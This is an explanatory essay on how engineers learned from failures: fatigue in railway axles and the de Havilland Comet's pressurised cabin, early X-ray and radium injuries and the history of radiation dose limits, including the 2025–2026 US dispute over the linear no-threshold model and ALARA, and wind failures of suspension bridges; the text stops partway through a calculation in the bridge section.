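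If the axle were 4 per cent thicker and carried the original load, the stress would drop from 18,000 psi to 16,000, because bending stress falls with the cube of the diameter. That is below the endurance limit, so the axle should last until something else wears out. An engineer who knew only the iron's strength in a single pull would have had no reason to think that adding a sixth of an inch to a four-inch axle mattered so much.

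Wöhler turned his results into rules. He added a factor of safety of 2 against fatigue to his factor of 2 against a single pull, but only for smooth parts. Riveted joints and other awkward shapes needed their own tests. German railway regulations limited the load on an axle according to its material and diameter, and governed the curve that Rankine had asked for at the shoulder. Looking back in 1870, Wöhler mocked the earlier attempts to explain the breakages by vibration, "earth magnetism and other dark notions", when the axles had simply been too weak.

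All this came long before anyone could see what was happening inside the metal. In 1903 Ewing and Humfrey examined specimens from a rotating-bar test under the microscope and saw fine *slip bands*, where layers within a crystal had slid over one another. Schütz thinks this was probably the first description of fatigue at that scale. *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles* (Smith and Hillmansen, 2004) calls the earlier knowledge "phenomenological", meaning that it described how the metal behaved without explaining why. That knowledge was still an adequate theory for axles, because an engineer could use it to predict the life of an axle that nobody had built yet.

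Axles still kept breaking. In June 1870 one failed on a goods train at Newark in England, and an excursion train ran into the wreckage, killing 18 people. Another axle failure killed 24 near Penistone in 1884. Engineers could not use Wöhler's figures to find a hidden flaw in a particular axle, or to strengthen the thousands that railways already owned. German and Austrian steelmakers also protested vehemently when he proposed official minimum strengths for iron and steel.

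### The Comet's cabin

Aluminium alloys, unlike steel, generally have no endurance limit. Enough repetitions of any stress, however low, will break them, so an aircraft designer has to know how many stress cycles a part will undergo. By about 1950, after several transport aircraft had lost wings unexpectedly early, designers accepted that they had to test wings for fatigue, but they had not yet applied the same thinking to cabins.

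The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. To fly economically, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, where the air is too thin to breathe. At 40,000 feet, its cabin held air at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. The pressure inside was then 8.25 psi higher than outside, a difference about 50% greater than in other airliners. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once.

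The Comet's cabin was a thin-walled pressure vessel, 10 feet 3 inches across, with skin 0.036 inches thick beside the windows. At a pressure difference of 8.25 psi, the hoop stress formula gives 8.25 × 123 / (2 × 0.036), or about 14,000 psi, ignoring support from the internal frames. The alloy's breaking strength was about 65,000 psi, more than four times that, but the load in the skin has to pass around the windows, which concentrates stress at their corners. De Havilland calculated an average of 28,000 psi over the two or three inches nearest a corner and relied on tests for the rest.

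British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without stretching permanently, and twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½ times its working pressure and tested sections of it to twice. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), both the company and the Air Registration Board, which set the British rules, believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

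On 10 January 1954 a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up near Elba at about 27,000 feet, in the middle of a radio message. All 35 people on board died. BOAC withdrew its Comets, modified them and put them back into service on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, also while climbing out of Rome, killing 21 people. The two aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. A third Comet had crashed near Calcutta in May 1953, but an Indian court blamed a violent storm, and the British Court saw no sufficient reason to disagree.

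### The water-tank test

Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided after the Naples accident to test a complete cabin. By early June his staff had the Comet G-ALYU in a specially built tank. They filled the tank and the cabin with water together, so that the weight of the water inside would not strain the structure, and then pumped more into the cabin to raise its pressure. They used water, as boiler inspectors do, because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

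Each cycle simulated one flight. While the pressure rose and fell, machinery bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every thousand cycles, the engineers raised the pressure to 11 psi, 1⅓ times the working pressure, the level airlines used for proof tests.

G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more pressure cycles in the tank, 3,060 in all, the cabin split open from the corner of an escape-hatch window. Algae from the water had stained part of the broken edge, so a crack must have been open there for several cycles before it suddenly spread. The cabin failed during one of the 11 psi tests, but the Court thought that a few more ordinary cycles would have had much the same effect. Percy Walker, who ran the structures department, suggested that 3,060 cycles in the tank might equal about 2,500 real flights, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the jolts of take-off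 and landing.

Farnborough's engineers then glued strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the corners of similar windows. They estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin, two-thirds of the stress that would break the alloy in a single loading.

In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof, containing two windows for radio aerials. The skin had split along the top of the cabin, through the corners of the windows, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole beside one window. The sea off Naples was too deep for the Navy to recover comparable evidence, so investigators could say only that the same explanation appeared to fit that crash.

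One witness, Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He pointed out that if 3,000 flights was a fair average life, it would be surprising for two cabins to fail at around 1,000. Walker replied that supposedly identical structures under high stress vary in life by at least nine to one, whereas the three Comets differed by little more than three to one. Tye could not suggest another explanation, and the Court accepted fatigue as the cause.

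### How a proof test can mislead

De Havilland had tested a Comet cabin for fatigue before either accident. In July 1953, when the Comet had been carrying passengers for more than a year, the company took a 26-foot front section of cabin left over from its strength tests and applied the working pressure about 16,000 times. Counting earlier tests, the section had been through 18,000 cycles when a crack spread from a small defect at the corner of a window. De Havilland wanted a life of 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so it took the result as proof of an ample margin.

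After the Elba accident, de Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 test cycles removed any doubt about the cabin, and this drew attention away from the real cause. A committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board considered engine fires, gusts, faulty controls and fatigue in the wings, and ordered a long list of modifications. Lord Brabazon, the Board's chairman, told the minister that these would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Naples aircraft broke up sixteen days after Comets returned to service.

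Proof tests had given no warning either. Engineers had pressurised the Elba aircraft to 11 psi two months before it was lost, and the Naples aircraft less than eight weeks before. A cracked cabin can pass such a test if the crack is still short.

De Havilland objected that Farnborough's estimate of 43,000 psi could not be right. By that estimate, the stress in the company's own test at twice the working pressure would have been 86,000 psi, well above the alloy's breaking strength, yet the section had survived. The reason it survived also helps to explain the 18,000 cycles.

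The alloy's specification allowed it to start stretching permanently at about 45,000 psi. Suppose for simplicity that the stress at the corner stops rising there and the metal just stretches. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin, still elastic, springs back and squeezes the stretched corner. The stress falls by the full 86,000 psi, from 45,000 psi to −41,000 psi (compression). The next time the cabin reaches its working pressure, the stress at the corner rises by 43,000 psi and peaks at only 2,000 psi. In a cabin that has never been overloaded, the stress at the same corner goes from 0 to 43,000 psi on each flight. The swing is the same size in both cabins, but the peak is much lower in the overloaded one, and Wöhler had shown that metal then survives more cycles.

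This is a simplified account of how an overload can lengthen a metal part's life. Before the fatigue test, De Havilland had loaded its test section about 30 times to pressures between its working pressure and twice that. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), attributes the section's long life in the test largely to these overloads. No Comet in airline service had been pressurised to twice its working pressure.

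The Court was more cautious and called the overload "at any rate a partial explanation". A stiff bulkhead also closed the open end of the test section, near the windows, and may have changed the stress around them. And de Havilland had applied only cabin pressure, without bending the wings.

A later experiment gives some idea of how much that last omission mattered. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) tested another Comet, G-ALYR, under pressure alone, as reported in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*. They saw the first crack at 5,248 cycles and had to repair the window at 6,042, when the crack was about to spread rapidly.

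| Cabin | Loads | Ever at twice working pressure? | Flights or cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Pressure only | Yes | 18,000 |
| G-ALYR | Pressure only | No | About 6,000 (failure imminent) |
| G-ALYU | Pressure and wing bending | No | 3,060 |
| Elba aircraft | Real flights | No | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft (probable fatigue) | Real flights | No | 900 |

Leaving out the wing loads roughly doubled the life of G-ALYR compared with G-ALYU. De Havilland's section lasted three times as long as G-ALYR, and the overload, the bulkhead and chance may all have contributed to that difference. With only one specimen of each kind and a natural spread of nine to one in fatigue life, nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

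### Whether theory was missing, and what changed

Engineers knew much more about fatigue when the Comet was designed than they had in Rankine's time. The scientists and engineers who advised the Court noted that people had studied fatigue for a century and that the principles of designing against it were simple and "widely known". There were also ways to calculate the stress around a window, but de Havilland did not think them reliable enough to use. When Hall made such a calculation for the inquiry, it supported the strain-gauge estimate.

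The designers had no reason to think that the cabin was at risk. Most of the fatigue failures they had seen came after hundreds of thousands or millions of cycles at low stress. Failure after a few thousand cycles at high stress was rare, because hardly anyone designed parts to work so close to their limit. Experts inside and outside the company wrongly believed that a cabin that passed a test at twice its working pressure was also safe from fatigue. This fits Downer's description of an epistemic accident, and the Court found nobody negligent.

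Evidence from Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, casts some doubt on this verdict. He told the inquiry that he had known an overload might lengthen the life of the test section, but thought 18,000 cycles was enough to cover the difference. The Court considered this reasonable at the time. But with a spread of nine to one in fatigue life, if the test section was among the strongest, the weakest cabins might fail at 2,000 flights, even before allowing for the overload. A second fatigue test on a fresh cabin would probably have exposed the mistake without any new theory.

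Regulators drew much the same conclusion. The Air Registration Board announced that it would require tank tests of complete cabins, and at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and the other for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, British rules from July 1956 specified that the cabin used for fatigue testing must not have been through strength tests first. De Havilland promised thicker skins and stronger, redesigned windows to reduce the stress.

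Changing the shape of the windows was not enough by itself to prevent fatigue cracks. Every fatigue crack that Atkinson and colleagues found in G-ALYR had started at a rivet hole near the corner of an opening rather than at the edge of the opening. The rivets held a frame meant to strengthen the corner, but their holes created new weak points. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows that cracks also began at rivet holes in a later model with rounded windows.

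De Havilland had designed the Comet for a *safe life*, a number of flights after which the airline would repair or replace critical parts. Boeing and other manufacturers preferred *fail-safe* designs, in which the structure stops or redirects cracks and other parts can take the load if one breaks. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) credit the Comet with making the industry aware that airframes have a finite fatigue life and that fail-safe design matters.

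Inspection alone would have been a poor safeguard for the Comet. By the time a crack in G-ALYR's skin was a quarter of an inch long, that part of the skin had used up about 90 per cent of its life, and Atkinson's team found such cracks only because they had stripped the paint and knew where to look. Modern *damage-tolerance* rules therefore assume that cracks may be present and require the structure to stay safe between inspections. To set the intervals, engineers calculate how fast a crack will grow, using methods that draw heavily on the study of broken ships.

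## X-rays and radium

People who worked with X-rays could absorb a fatal dose without feeling anything, and those who died often did so decades later. This made the harm harder to notice than a burst boiler or a snapped axle, which was obvious at once to everyone nearby.

Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, Germany, discovered X-rays on 8 November 1895. He was experimenting with high-voltage current in a glass tube when a coated sheet of cardboard nearby began to glow. The rays passed through flesh more easily than through bone, so they could cast a skeleton's shadow on a photographic plate. Röntgen chose not to patent them, and doctors around the world soon took them up (Derham, *The great Galway x rays case 1904*, 2026). By mid-1896 Elizabeth Fleischman, a bookkeeper who had left high school early, had borrowed money for a machine and opened California's first X-ray laboratory (Surabhi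 and Ganti, *Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim*, 2025).

### Why the danger was hard to see

X-rays carry enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which can kill a living cell or alter its DNA. A large dose kills so many cells that the skin reddens, blisters or dies, usually days or weeks later. A smaller dose may cause no visible injury but alter a few cells, one of which may grow into a cancer many years later. In 1896 nobody knew that X-rays could cause cancer, and operators who burnt their hands had felt nothing during the exposure that would help them connect it with the burn.

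Operators also had no unit for measuring the rays. To judge how strong a tube was, they held a hand in the beam and saw how much the skin reddened. The test injured them, and they still could not reliably tell each other how much exposure was too much.

The hardest obstacle to overcome was *latency*, the time between a harmful exposure and the appearance of the harm. An engineer who wedged a safety valve shut might learn within hours that this was dangerous, but an X-ray operator could work carelessly for years, see no ill effects and reasonably conclude that the work was safe.

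### Burns, cancers and the first advice

The burns, at least, appeared quickly. Within three months of the discovery of X-rays, one experimenter had lost a patch of hair after trying to detect a coin through his head, according to Doll's *Hazards of ionising radiation* (1995). A month later Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes. By 1900 doctors and operators had documented at least 170 burns in the United States alone, according to Derham.

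For several years, some people blamed the rays themselves for the injuries, while others suspected electric charges, ultraviolet light, ozone forming in the tissues, or particles of platinum from the tube. One man who exposed his abdomen to the tube for two hours a day developed pain and diarrhoea. He recovered during a fortnight in the country, fell ill again when he resumed work, and recovered for good once he shielded himself with lead. This was good evidence by 1897, but it came from one person. According to Doll, people generally agreed that the rays were the cause from 1900, when Kienböck published experiments on rats. Rollins soon confirmed the results in Boston.

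Useful advice came before that agreement. In December 1896 Wolfram Fuchs, who ran an X-ray laboratory in Chicago and would die of X-ray injuries in 1907, told operators to keep exposures short, keep the tube at least 12 inches from the body and coat the skin with petroleum jelly. Historians usually treat this as the first published advice on radiation protection, and its three parts (time, distance and shielding) are still the basic methods. Petroleum jelly stops hardly any X-rays, but the rest of the advice was sound. Doubling the distance from a small source cuts the dose to about a quarter, and operators who stood back and worked quickly would have been safer whether the injuries came from the rays, ozone or electric charge.

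In 1902 Frieben, a doctor in Hamburg, published the first report of a cancer linked to X-rays, on a hand with chronically inflamed skin. Clarence Dally, Edison's assistant, died of skin cancer in October 1904. That November a newspaper reported Fleischman's advice that operators should work behind double plates of glass. She had also experimented with shields of lead and other metals. Surgeons amputated her right arm in 1905, and she died that August. By 1905 Heinrich Albers-Schönberg, the German radiologist who discovered that X-rays damaged rabbits' testes, was working in what a colleague called "a veritable suit of armour". He died of his injuries in 1921. Fleischman and Albers-Schönberg had both taken precautions, but only after receiving harmful doses.

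Patients were also suing by then. In late 1902 and early 1903, staff at Queen's College, Galway, X-rayed a boy's knee seven times while looking for a piece of a needle, and he developed a serious burn. His family sued for negligence, both sides called medical experts, and the family lost the case in 1904. No expert could have told the court the boy's dose, because there was still no agreed way to state one.

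### Counting the victims

*Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) is the best attempt to measure the danger to operators. It covers 404 people from a German memorial book who died through their work with X-rays or radium, plus eight Dutch victims missing from the book. Nearly two-thirds of those with a known profession were doctors. Skin cancer killed 270 of the 380 whose cause of death is known, and diseases of the blood killed 77. Another nine were electrocuted by the high voltages that drove the tubes.

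Nobody had kept a register of X-ray workers to set these deaths against, so Kemerink and colleagues estimated their number with a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologist marks some fish, puts them back and later takes a second catch. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in it, the catch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. Here the marked fish were future victims working in a particular country and year, and the second catch was a radiological society's list of members or of people at its congress:

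X-ray users = people on the list × (future victims at work / future victims on the list)

If, to use invented figures, 20 future victims were working in Germany in one year and 5 of them appeared on a list of 200 people, the estimate would be 200 × (20 / 5), or 800 users. The real estimates rose from about 270 users in 1900 to about 610 in 1903 in the United States, and from about 700 in 1905 to nearly 1,200 in 1908 in Germany.

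The risk to a beginner is the share of people starting X-ray work in a given year who would eventually die from it. For those who started in 1896, the estimated risk was 24 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in Germany. In the United States from 1900 to 1903, about 118 people a year took up the work, and on average 2.5 of them would die from it, a risk of 2.1 per cent. In Germany from 1905 to 1908, the figures were 2.8 out of about 220, or 1.3 per cent. The risk fell almost to zero by 1935, although it rose slightly around the First World War, when armies put poorly trained staff to work with primitive equipment.

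The figures for 1896 are the least certain, and Kemerink and colleagues call them "somewhat speculative". They had no membership lists that early, so they assumed that about the same number of people started each year. If several times that many started in 1896, much of the apparent fall in risk before 1900 would disappear. The fish-counting method also assumes that future victims were as likely as anyone else to join a society. If the heaviest users were more likely to join, the method undercounts users and overstates the risk. The memorial book probably omits some victims, which would make the risk look too low. Omissions could be most common among people who started late, because they were no longer pioneers and their cancers may have looked like anyone else's.

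Even so, the number of beginners who would later become victims fell while more people were using X-rays, so the work must have become much safer. Most of this improvement came before 1934, when the first official dose limits appeared. Operators learned to stay out of the beam and manufacturers learned to contain it, much as mechanics had been improving steamboat boilers before Congress required it. In the German lists, people who made or sold the equipment were 2.8 times as likely as doctors to become victims.

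### A delay of thirty years

Among the people who died of skin cancer, the median time from starting X-ray work to chronic inflammation of the skin was 6 years. The median was 17 years to a diagnosis of cancer or the loss of a finger, and 31 years to death. These figures exclude people who developed skin cancer but died of something else, and people who had also worked with radium. The delays varied widely. One victim, Friedrich Dessauer, began experimenting at 15 and died at 81, after more than a hundred operations.

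Half of the victims had started work by 1903, so a typical victim would have died in the mid-1930s. The German Röntgen Society put up a monument with 169 names in 1936 and had added 191 more by 1959.

People who study a long delay too early are also likely to underestimate it. In 1911 a German doctor, Hesse, gathered the known cases and put the average time from starting work at about 9 years to cancer and about 9½ years to death. The averages in later data are 19½ and 30½ years. Hesse had only fifteen years of X-ray work to look back on, so he could count only the people who had fallen ill quickly. If the delays before death follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Kemerink and colleagues found, only about one in twenty of the people who started in 1900 and eventually died of skin cancer had died by 1911.

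People learn quickly from accidents when the harm follows soon after the mistake, but harm from X-rays could take decades to appear. A hospital that improved its shielding in 1905 might have gone on losing staff until the 1940s from their earlier exposure, while a hospital that had become careless might have had no deaths. Several operators believed they were naturally immune until their skin broke down years after they had reduced their exposure, and by then giving up the work did little good.

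### The tolerance dose

Setting an exposure limit required a unit of dose. Early radiologists used the *erythema dose*, the amount of radiation that turns the skin red, but this amount varied with the voltage of the tube, the speed of the exposure and the patient's skin. Modern rules use the millisievert (mSv), which measures the energy that tissue absorbs, adjusted for how much damage each kind of radiation does. People receive two or three mSv a year from natural sources. A single exposure may start to redden the skin at about 2,000 mSv, although the erythema dose that radiologists used in the 1920s corresponds to about 6,000 mSv.

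In 1902 Rollins proposed a photographic-plate test that allowed roughly 100 mSv a day. He chose that level because it was about the lowest that a plate would easily show, and he had no biological evidence that it was safe.

In 1924 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller made the first serious attempt to base an exposure limit on observations of people, and he published it the following year. He visited shielded X-ray rooms and estimated the staff's doses from the current and voltage of the tubes, the filters, the distance and the hours of work. The staff seemed to be receiving about a tenth of an erythema dose a month, and none of them showed any sign of injury. He divided this figure by ten for safety and proposed a limit of one-hundredth of an erythema dose a month, or about 700 mSv a year. He called this a *tolerance dose*, one that the body could take indefinitely without harm. The Swedish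 physicist Rolf Sievert reached a similar figure by similar reasoning.

Mutscheller's argument relied on the absence of visible injuries, which is weak evidence when the group is small. If he had examined 20 workers and the true risk of injury were 14 per cent, he would still have had about a one in twenty chance of finding all of them healthy. Latency was a worse problem, since most cancers caused by work in the early 1920s would not appear until the late 1930s or after. His factor of ten was a margin against burns and other visible damage. It had the same weakness as a factor of safety that covers a single pull on an iron rod but not fatigue.

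In 1928 radiologists meeting in Stockholm adopted a physical unit, the röntgen, which measures how much X-rays ionize air. They also set up a committee on protection, which later became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Its founding members included Lauriston Taylor, a 26-year-old from the US National Bureau of Standards. He had joined the bureau the year before expecting to study X-ray spectra, but his supervisor left within a week and he ended up working on dose measurement (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi 2025, *Lauriston Taylor*). The committee's first recommendations covered matters such as lead shielding and working hours. In 1934 it added a dose limit of 0.2 röntgen a day, while an American committee chose a limit of half that.

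| Year | Recommended by | Limit as stated | Approximate mSv a year | Estimated risk of fatal cancer from one year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Mutscheller | 1/100 of an erythema dose a month | 700 | 2.8% |
| 1934 | International committee | 0.2 röntgen a day | 500 | 2% |
| 1950 | ICRP | 0.3 röntgen a week | 150 | 0.6% |
| 1958 | ICRP | 5 rem a year, on average | 50 | 0.2% |
| 1990 | ICRP | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any one year | 20 | 0.08% |

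The conversions are rough, because the early limits applied to radiation measured in air or at the skin and the later ones to the whole body. The last column uses the ICRP's 1990 estimate that if 100 workers each receive 1,000 mSv at a low rate, about 4 will die of a cancer they would not otherwise have had. By that estimate, a single year at the dose Mutscheller considered harmless carried a greater risk of death than a whole career in X-rays did for someone who started in Germany between 1905 and 1908. However, the figures for those early workers leave out cancers that nobody recognised as the result of radiation, so the comparison understates their risk.

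### The dial painters

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898. It gives off radiation continuously, and because its half-life is 1,600 years, it hardly weakens in a human lifetime. Manufacturers mixed tiny amounts of it into paint to make watch dials glow in the dark. At a factory in New Jersey, young women painted the numerals with fine brushes. They used their lips to bring the bristles to a point, and swallowed a little paint each time. The body treats radium much like calcium and stores some of it in the bones, where it keeps irradiating the surrounding tissue.

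In 1925 the statistician Frederick Hoffman reported that 12 of these women had persistent infections of the jaw, some with severe anaemia, and that four had died. Six years later Harrison Martland, a local pathologist, counted 18 deaths from the work among about 800 women, all among the few who had worked there for more than two years. Most had severe anaemia, but five had died of bone sarcoma, a cancer that accounted for no more than 0.1 per cent of deaths in ordinary series of autopsies. Doll considers that comparison "hardly fair", because Martland compared a few women who had died of occupational disease with deaths of every kind. Doll still thinks the connection was inescapable, because the cancers had all grown in bone that was already badly damaged and the women's bones contained a lot of radium.

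Unlike a dose of X-rays, radium stayed in the body and could still be measured when illness appeared. In the 1930s the physicist Robley Evans worked out how to measure it in living people. By 1941 doctors had followed 27 people for about a decade and compared their health with the amount of radium they carried. Harm seemed to require at least 1 microgram, a millionth of a gram. An American committee divided that by ten and set a limit of 0.1 microgram, known as a *body burden*. Its members agreed that they would be comfortable with that much radium in their own children.

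The committee reasoned much as Mutscheller had, setting its limit at a tenth of a level that appeared to do harm and relying on a good deal of judgement. But it had measurements from both ill and healthy people, and it had waited long enough for some cancers to appear. In 1944 the Manhattan Project used the radium limit to work out the first limit for plutonium. The radium limit was essentially still in force in 1995, long after the X-ray limits of the same period had been dropped.

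### Cancer without a threshold

A tolerance dose can exist only if there is a threshold, a dose below which the body suffers no harm. Burns have a threshold because the skin can replace some lost cells. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller found that X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies roughly in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a threshold. Scientists accepted that the same was probably true of inherited damage in people. But most thought cancer came from visible injury to tissue, and that anyone who avoided the injury would also avoid the cancer. Martland, an early exception, wondered in 1931 whether radiation caused cancer by mutating ordinary body cells, and saw that if so, there was unlikely to be a safe dose.

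In 1944, an American doctor named March compared the causes of death of radiologists with those of other physicians. Leukaemia accounted for 4.6 per cent of 173 deaths among the radiologists but 0.44 per cent of more than 50,000 among the others. That is about eight deaths among the radiologists, when fewer than one would be expected at the other doctors' rate. No individual case could have shown this, because leukaemia caused by radiation looks like any other. The finding suggests that a memorial book is an incomplete guide to risk, since families and colleagues could list only the deaths they already blamed on radiation.

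American and Japanese researchers studied survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings, and by 1952 they had conclusive evidence that radiation increased the risk of leukaemia. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout around the world, and governments urgently wanted to know the effects of small doses. Researchers began to follow about 120,000 residents of the two cities, in a study that still provides the main evidence on long-term effects. Leukaemia appeared 2 to 25 years after exposure, and most solid tumours appeared after 25 to 40 years.

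In 1954 Taylor's American committee replaced the tolerance dose with a *maximum permissible dose*, which carried a risk the committee considered acceptable. The ICRP's limit of 50 mSv a year followed in the late 1950s. The immediate worry was inherited damage, partly because an early analysis had suggested that the atomic bombs had altered the ratio of boys to girls among survivors' children. That analysis was wrong, and by 1995 nobody had observed inherited damage from radiation in humans. However, the cancers that appeared later justified the tighter limit.

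The new approach rests on the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), under which extra cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero:

extra risk = dose × risk per unit of dose

In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) compared radiation with other dangers at work. In safe industries, about one worker in 10,000 died in an accident each year. Data from atomic bomb survivors suggested at the time that every 1,000 mSv carried a 1 per cent risk of fatal cancer, so a worker who received 10 mSv in a year faced the same risk of one in 10,000. The ICRP expected average doses to stay below 10 mSv a year under its existing limit of 50 mSv, so it kept that limit. By 1990, new estimates of the survivors' doses and more cancers among them had raised the estimated risk to 4 per cent, and the ICRP lowered the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year.

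If every dose carries some risk, staying below the limit does not make work safe. So the ICRP also asked employers to reduce doses further where they reasonably could. The American version of this rule is that doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA.

### The dispute over low doses

Among the atomic bomb survivors, the risk of solid cancer rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, chance variation and small biases hide any effect. Around 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers. If the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is right and each 1,000 mSv adds 4 percentage points to that risk, a dose of 10 mSv raises it to 20.04 per cent. With the usual statistical test, researchers would need to follow more than seven million people with that dose, and as many without it, to have an even chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 mSv, fewer than 800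 people in each group would be enough.

Critics of LNT argue that it ignores the fact that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to small doses. They also point out that the survivors received their radiation in an instant, whereas workers receive it over years. Some claim that a little radiation is good for people, which is called *hormesis*. Defenders reply that repair sometimes fails, that a single track of radiation may be enough to start a cancer, and that nobody has demonstrated a threshold. No one has shown harm at very low doses, as the critics say, but the studies are far too small to rule it out. Concluding from them that such doses are safe would repeat Mutscheller's mistake of treating an absence of visible injury as proof of safety.

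In the United States the argument has moved from journals to regulation. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order to speed up nuclear power. The order stated that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and directed the federal regulator to reconsider both and consider fixed limits instead. The Department of Energy removed ALARA from its own rules later that year without a public rulemaking, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026).

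The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule it proposed in July 2026. The rule would abolish ALARA but keep a linear model, because the agency could find no alternative with scientific support. In 2021 the agency had turned down three petitions, based largely on hormesis, to abandon LNT. It also rejected basing regulation on a safe threshold for cancer, citing a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold could be no higher than 10 mSv. The American limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, because the agency never adopted the ICRP's reduction to 20.

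The proposal would keep the standard limits, though plants could apply for higher limits for the public in particular cases. Below the limits, fixed steps would replace the general duty to reduce doses. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those who might receive more than 5. They could refuse further protection that cost too much, and the agency's example of a reasonable ceiling is $5,200 for every 10 mSv avoided. At the ICRP's 1990 estimate of risk, that comes to about $13 million for each death prevented. This calculation assumes that small doses carry some risk, so the new test still relies on the model behind ALARA.

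Supporters of the change say that "reasonably achievable" has come to mean "as low as possible". The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has complained that plants now minimise doses without weighing the cost, and that this can do more harm than good. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees. It argues that inspectors have applied the rule inconsistently and that the expense discourages a useful source of energy. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Existing plants could keep their current programmes.

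Opponents object that the agency has upheld the science while dropping the precaution that follows from it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, maintains in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that no level of exposure is safe, and its scientist Chanese Forté has accused the government of putting companies' interests ahead of evidence. Pappas (2026) writes in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people who live near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now.

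Both sides can find support in the agency's own document. ALARA may well have led to some wasteful spending, but the draft analysis estimates that the whole rule would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, though it does not quantify every benefit. On the linear model, a worker who received the full 50 mSv every year would run a one in 500 risk of fatal cancer for each year of work, which is hard to call negligible. The harm from the change would therefore depend mainly on whether employers let doses rise towards the limit. If they do, most of the resulting cancers would not appear for decades, and they would be hard to distinguish from other cancers. The agency plans to publish its final rule on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

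## Suspension bridges in wind

In a suspension bridge, the roadway hangs from cables strung between towers. This allows very long spans but leaves the roadway free to move in the wind. The danger was much easier to see than that of X-rays. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (Gazzola, 2013) reports that ten suspension bridges collapsed or suffered major damage in windstorms between 1818 and 1889. By the end of that period, engineers had methods for building bridges that withstood gales, although they could not calculate how much protection a bridge needed. A later generation of engineers stopped using those methods.

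### Early failures and Roebling's remedy

The Chain Pier at Brighton, England, had four suspended spans. Gales wrecked part of it in 1833 and again in 1836. William Reid, who watched the second storm, wrote that all four spans rose and fell about equally for a long time. Soon after midday, the third began to swing so much more than the others that he doubted it would survive. In 1839 a gale badly damaged the Menai bridge in Wales. The deck moved in waves that ran across it at an angle, so its two edges did not move together. The bridge's engineers had expected simple waves from end to end.

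In 1854 wind brought down the bridge over the Ohio at Wheeling, which had the longest span in the world when it opened. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015) lists Brighton and Wheeling among the collapses in which the deck twisted.

John Roebling, the engineer who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, deliberately protected his bridges against wind in three ways. He made the decks heavy, so that it took more force to set them moving. He stiffened them with trusses, deep open frameworks of iron or steel running the length of the bridge. He also ran straight cables, called stays, from the towers to the deck to hold it in place. These methods worked, although he had no theory of how a steady wind could make a deck oscillate. After the bridge at Niagara-Clifton fell in 1889, no major suspension bridge failed for five decades, according to *Lessons from the failure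 of a great machine*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation.

### How deflection theory led to shallower decks

Early designers relied on the truss to spread the weight of a train or wagon along the cables, and they sized it as if the cables kept their shape under the load. In 1888 the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published a more accurate method, *deflection theory*, which accounted for the cables' movement. A passing lorry hardly bends the cables of a long, heavy bridge, even without much help from a truss, because the bridge's own weight already pulls them tight. A washing line full of wet clothes likewise hardly dips when a bird lands on it. Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer, used the theory on the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909, and became its leading advocate.

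A rough calculation shows how little the truss matters. Suppose a load pushes half of the main span down and the other half up, in a single wave. The girders and the cables both resist, and the ratio of their contributions is

girders / cables = bending stiffness of girders × (2π / wavelength)² / tension in cables

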